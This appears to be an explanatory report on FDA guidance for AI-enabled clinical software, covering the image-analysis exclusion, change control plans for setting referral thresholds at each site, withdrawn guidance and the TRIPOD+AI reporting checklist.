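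In the United States, software that supports clinicians' decisions can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, one of which is that it does not analyse medical images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) updated its guidance on such software on 6 January 2026, and Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* still lists that condition. An image classifier with a referral threshold therefore does not qualify for the exemption.

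The document closest to the subject is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance issued in January 2025 that covers a product's whole life, from design through use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, interprets it as calling for developers to validate performance across representative populations and to monitor for drift after release. For a referral system, a natural way to present that evidence would be to report the referral rate and the error rate on retained cases at each site. FDA still lists the final version as planned guidance, on the second of its two priority lists.

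Resetting a threshold at each hospital changes a device that the FDA has already reviewed. The FDA's final guidance on such changes is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). According to a summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens, such a plan describes which modifications the manufacturer will make and how it will assess them. A local threshold looks like a good candidate, since the manufacturer can state beforehand how many local cases it will label, which error rate it will accept and how it will check the result. The FDA would judge each plan individually, and FDA guidance does not create legally enforceable duties.

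Developers should also check which guidance is still in force. On 7 January 2026, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026).

For published studies, the relevant standard is TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist of 27 items for papers on clinical prediction models, which replaced a 2015 version. Under it, authors should explain how they chose any threshold, give performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and describe how they handled differences between clusters such as hospitals. A paper can meet these reporting requirements and still describe a weak test. The confidence intervals show only how precisely the study measured performance. To show whether an uncertainty score finds the wrong predictions, authors also have to report the referral rate and the error rate on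 retained cases at each site.
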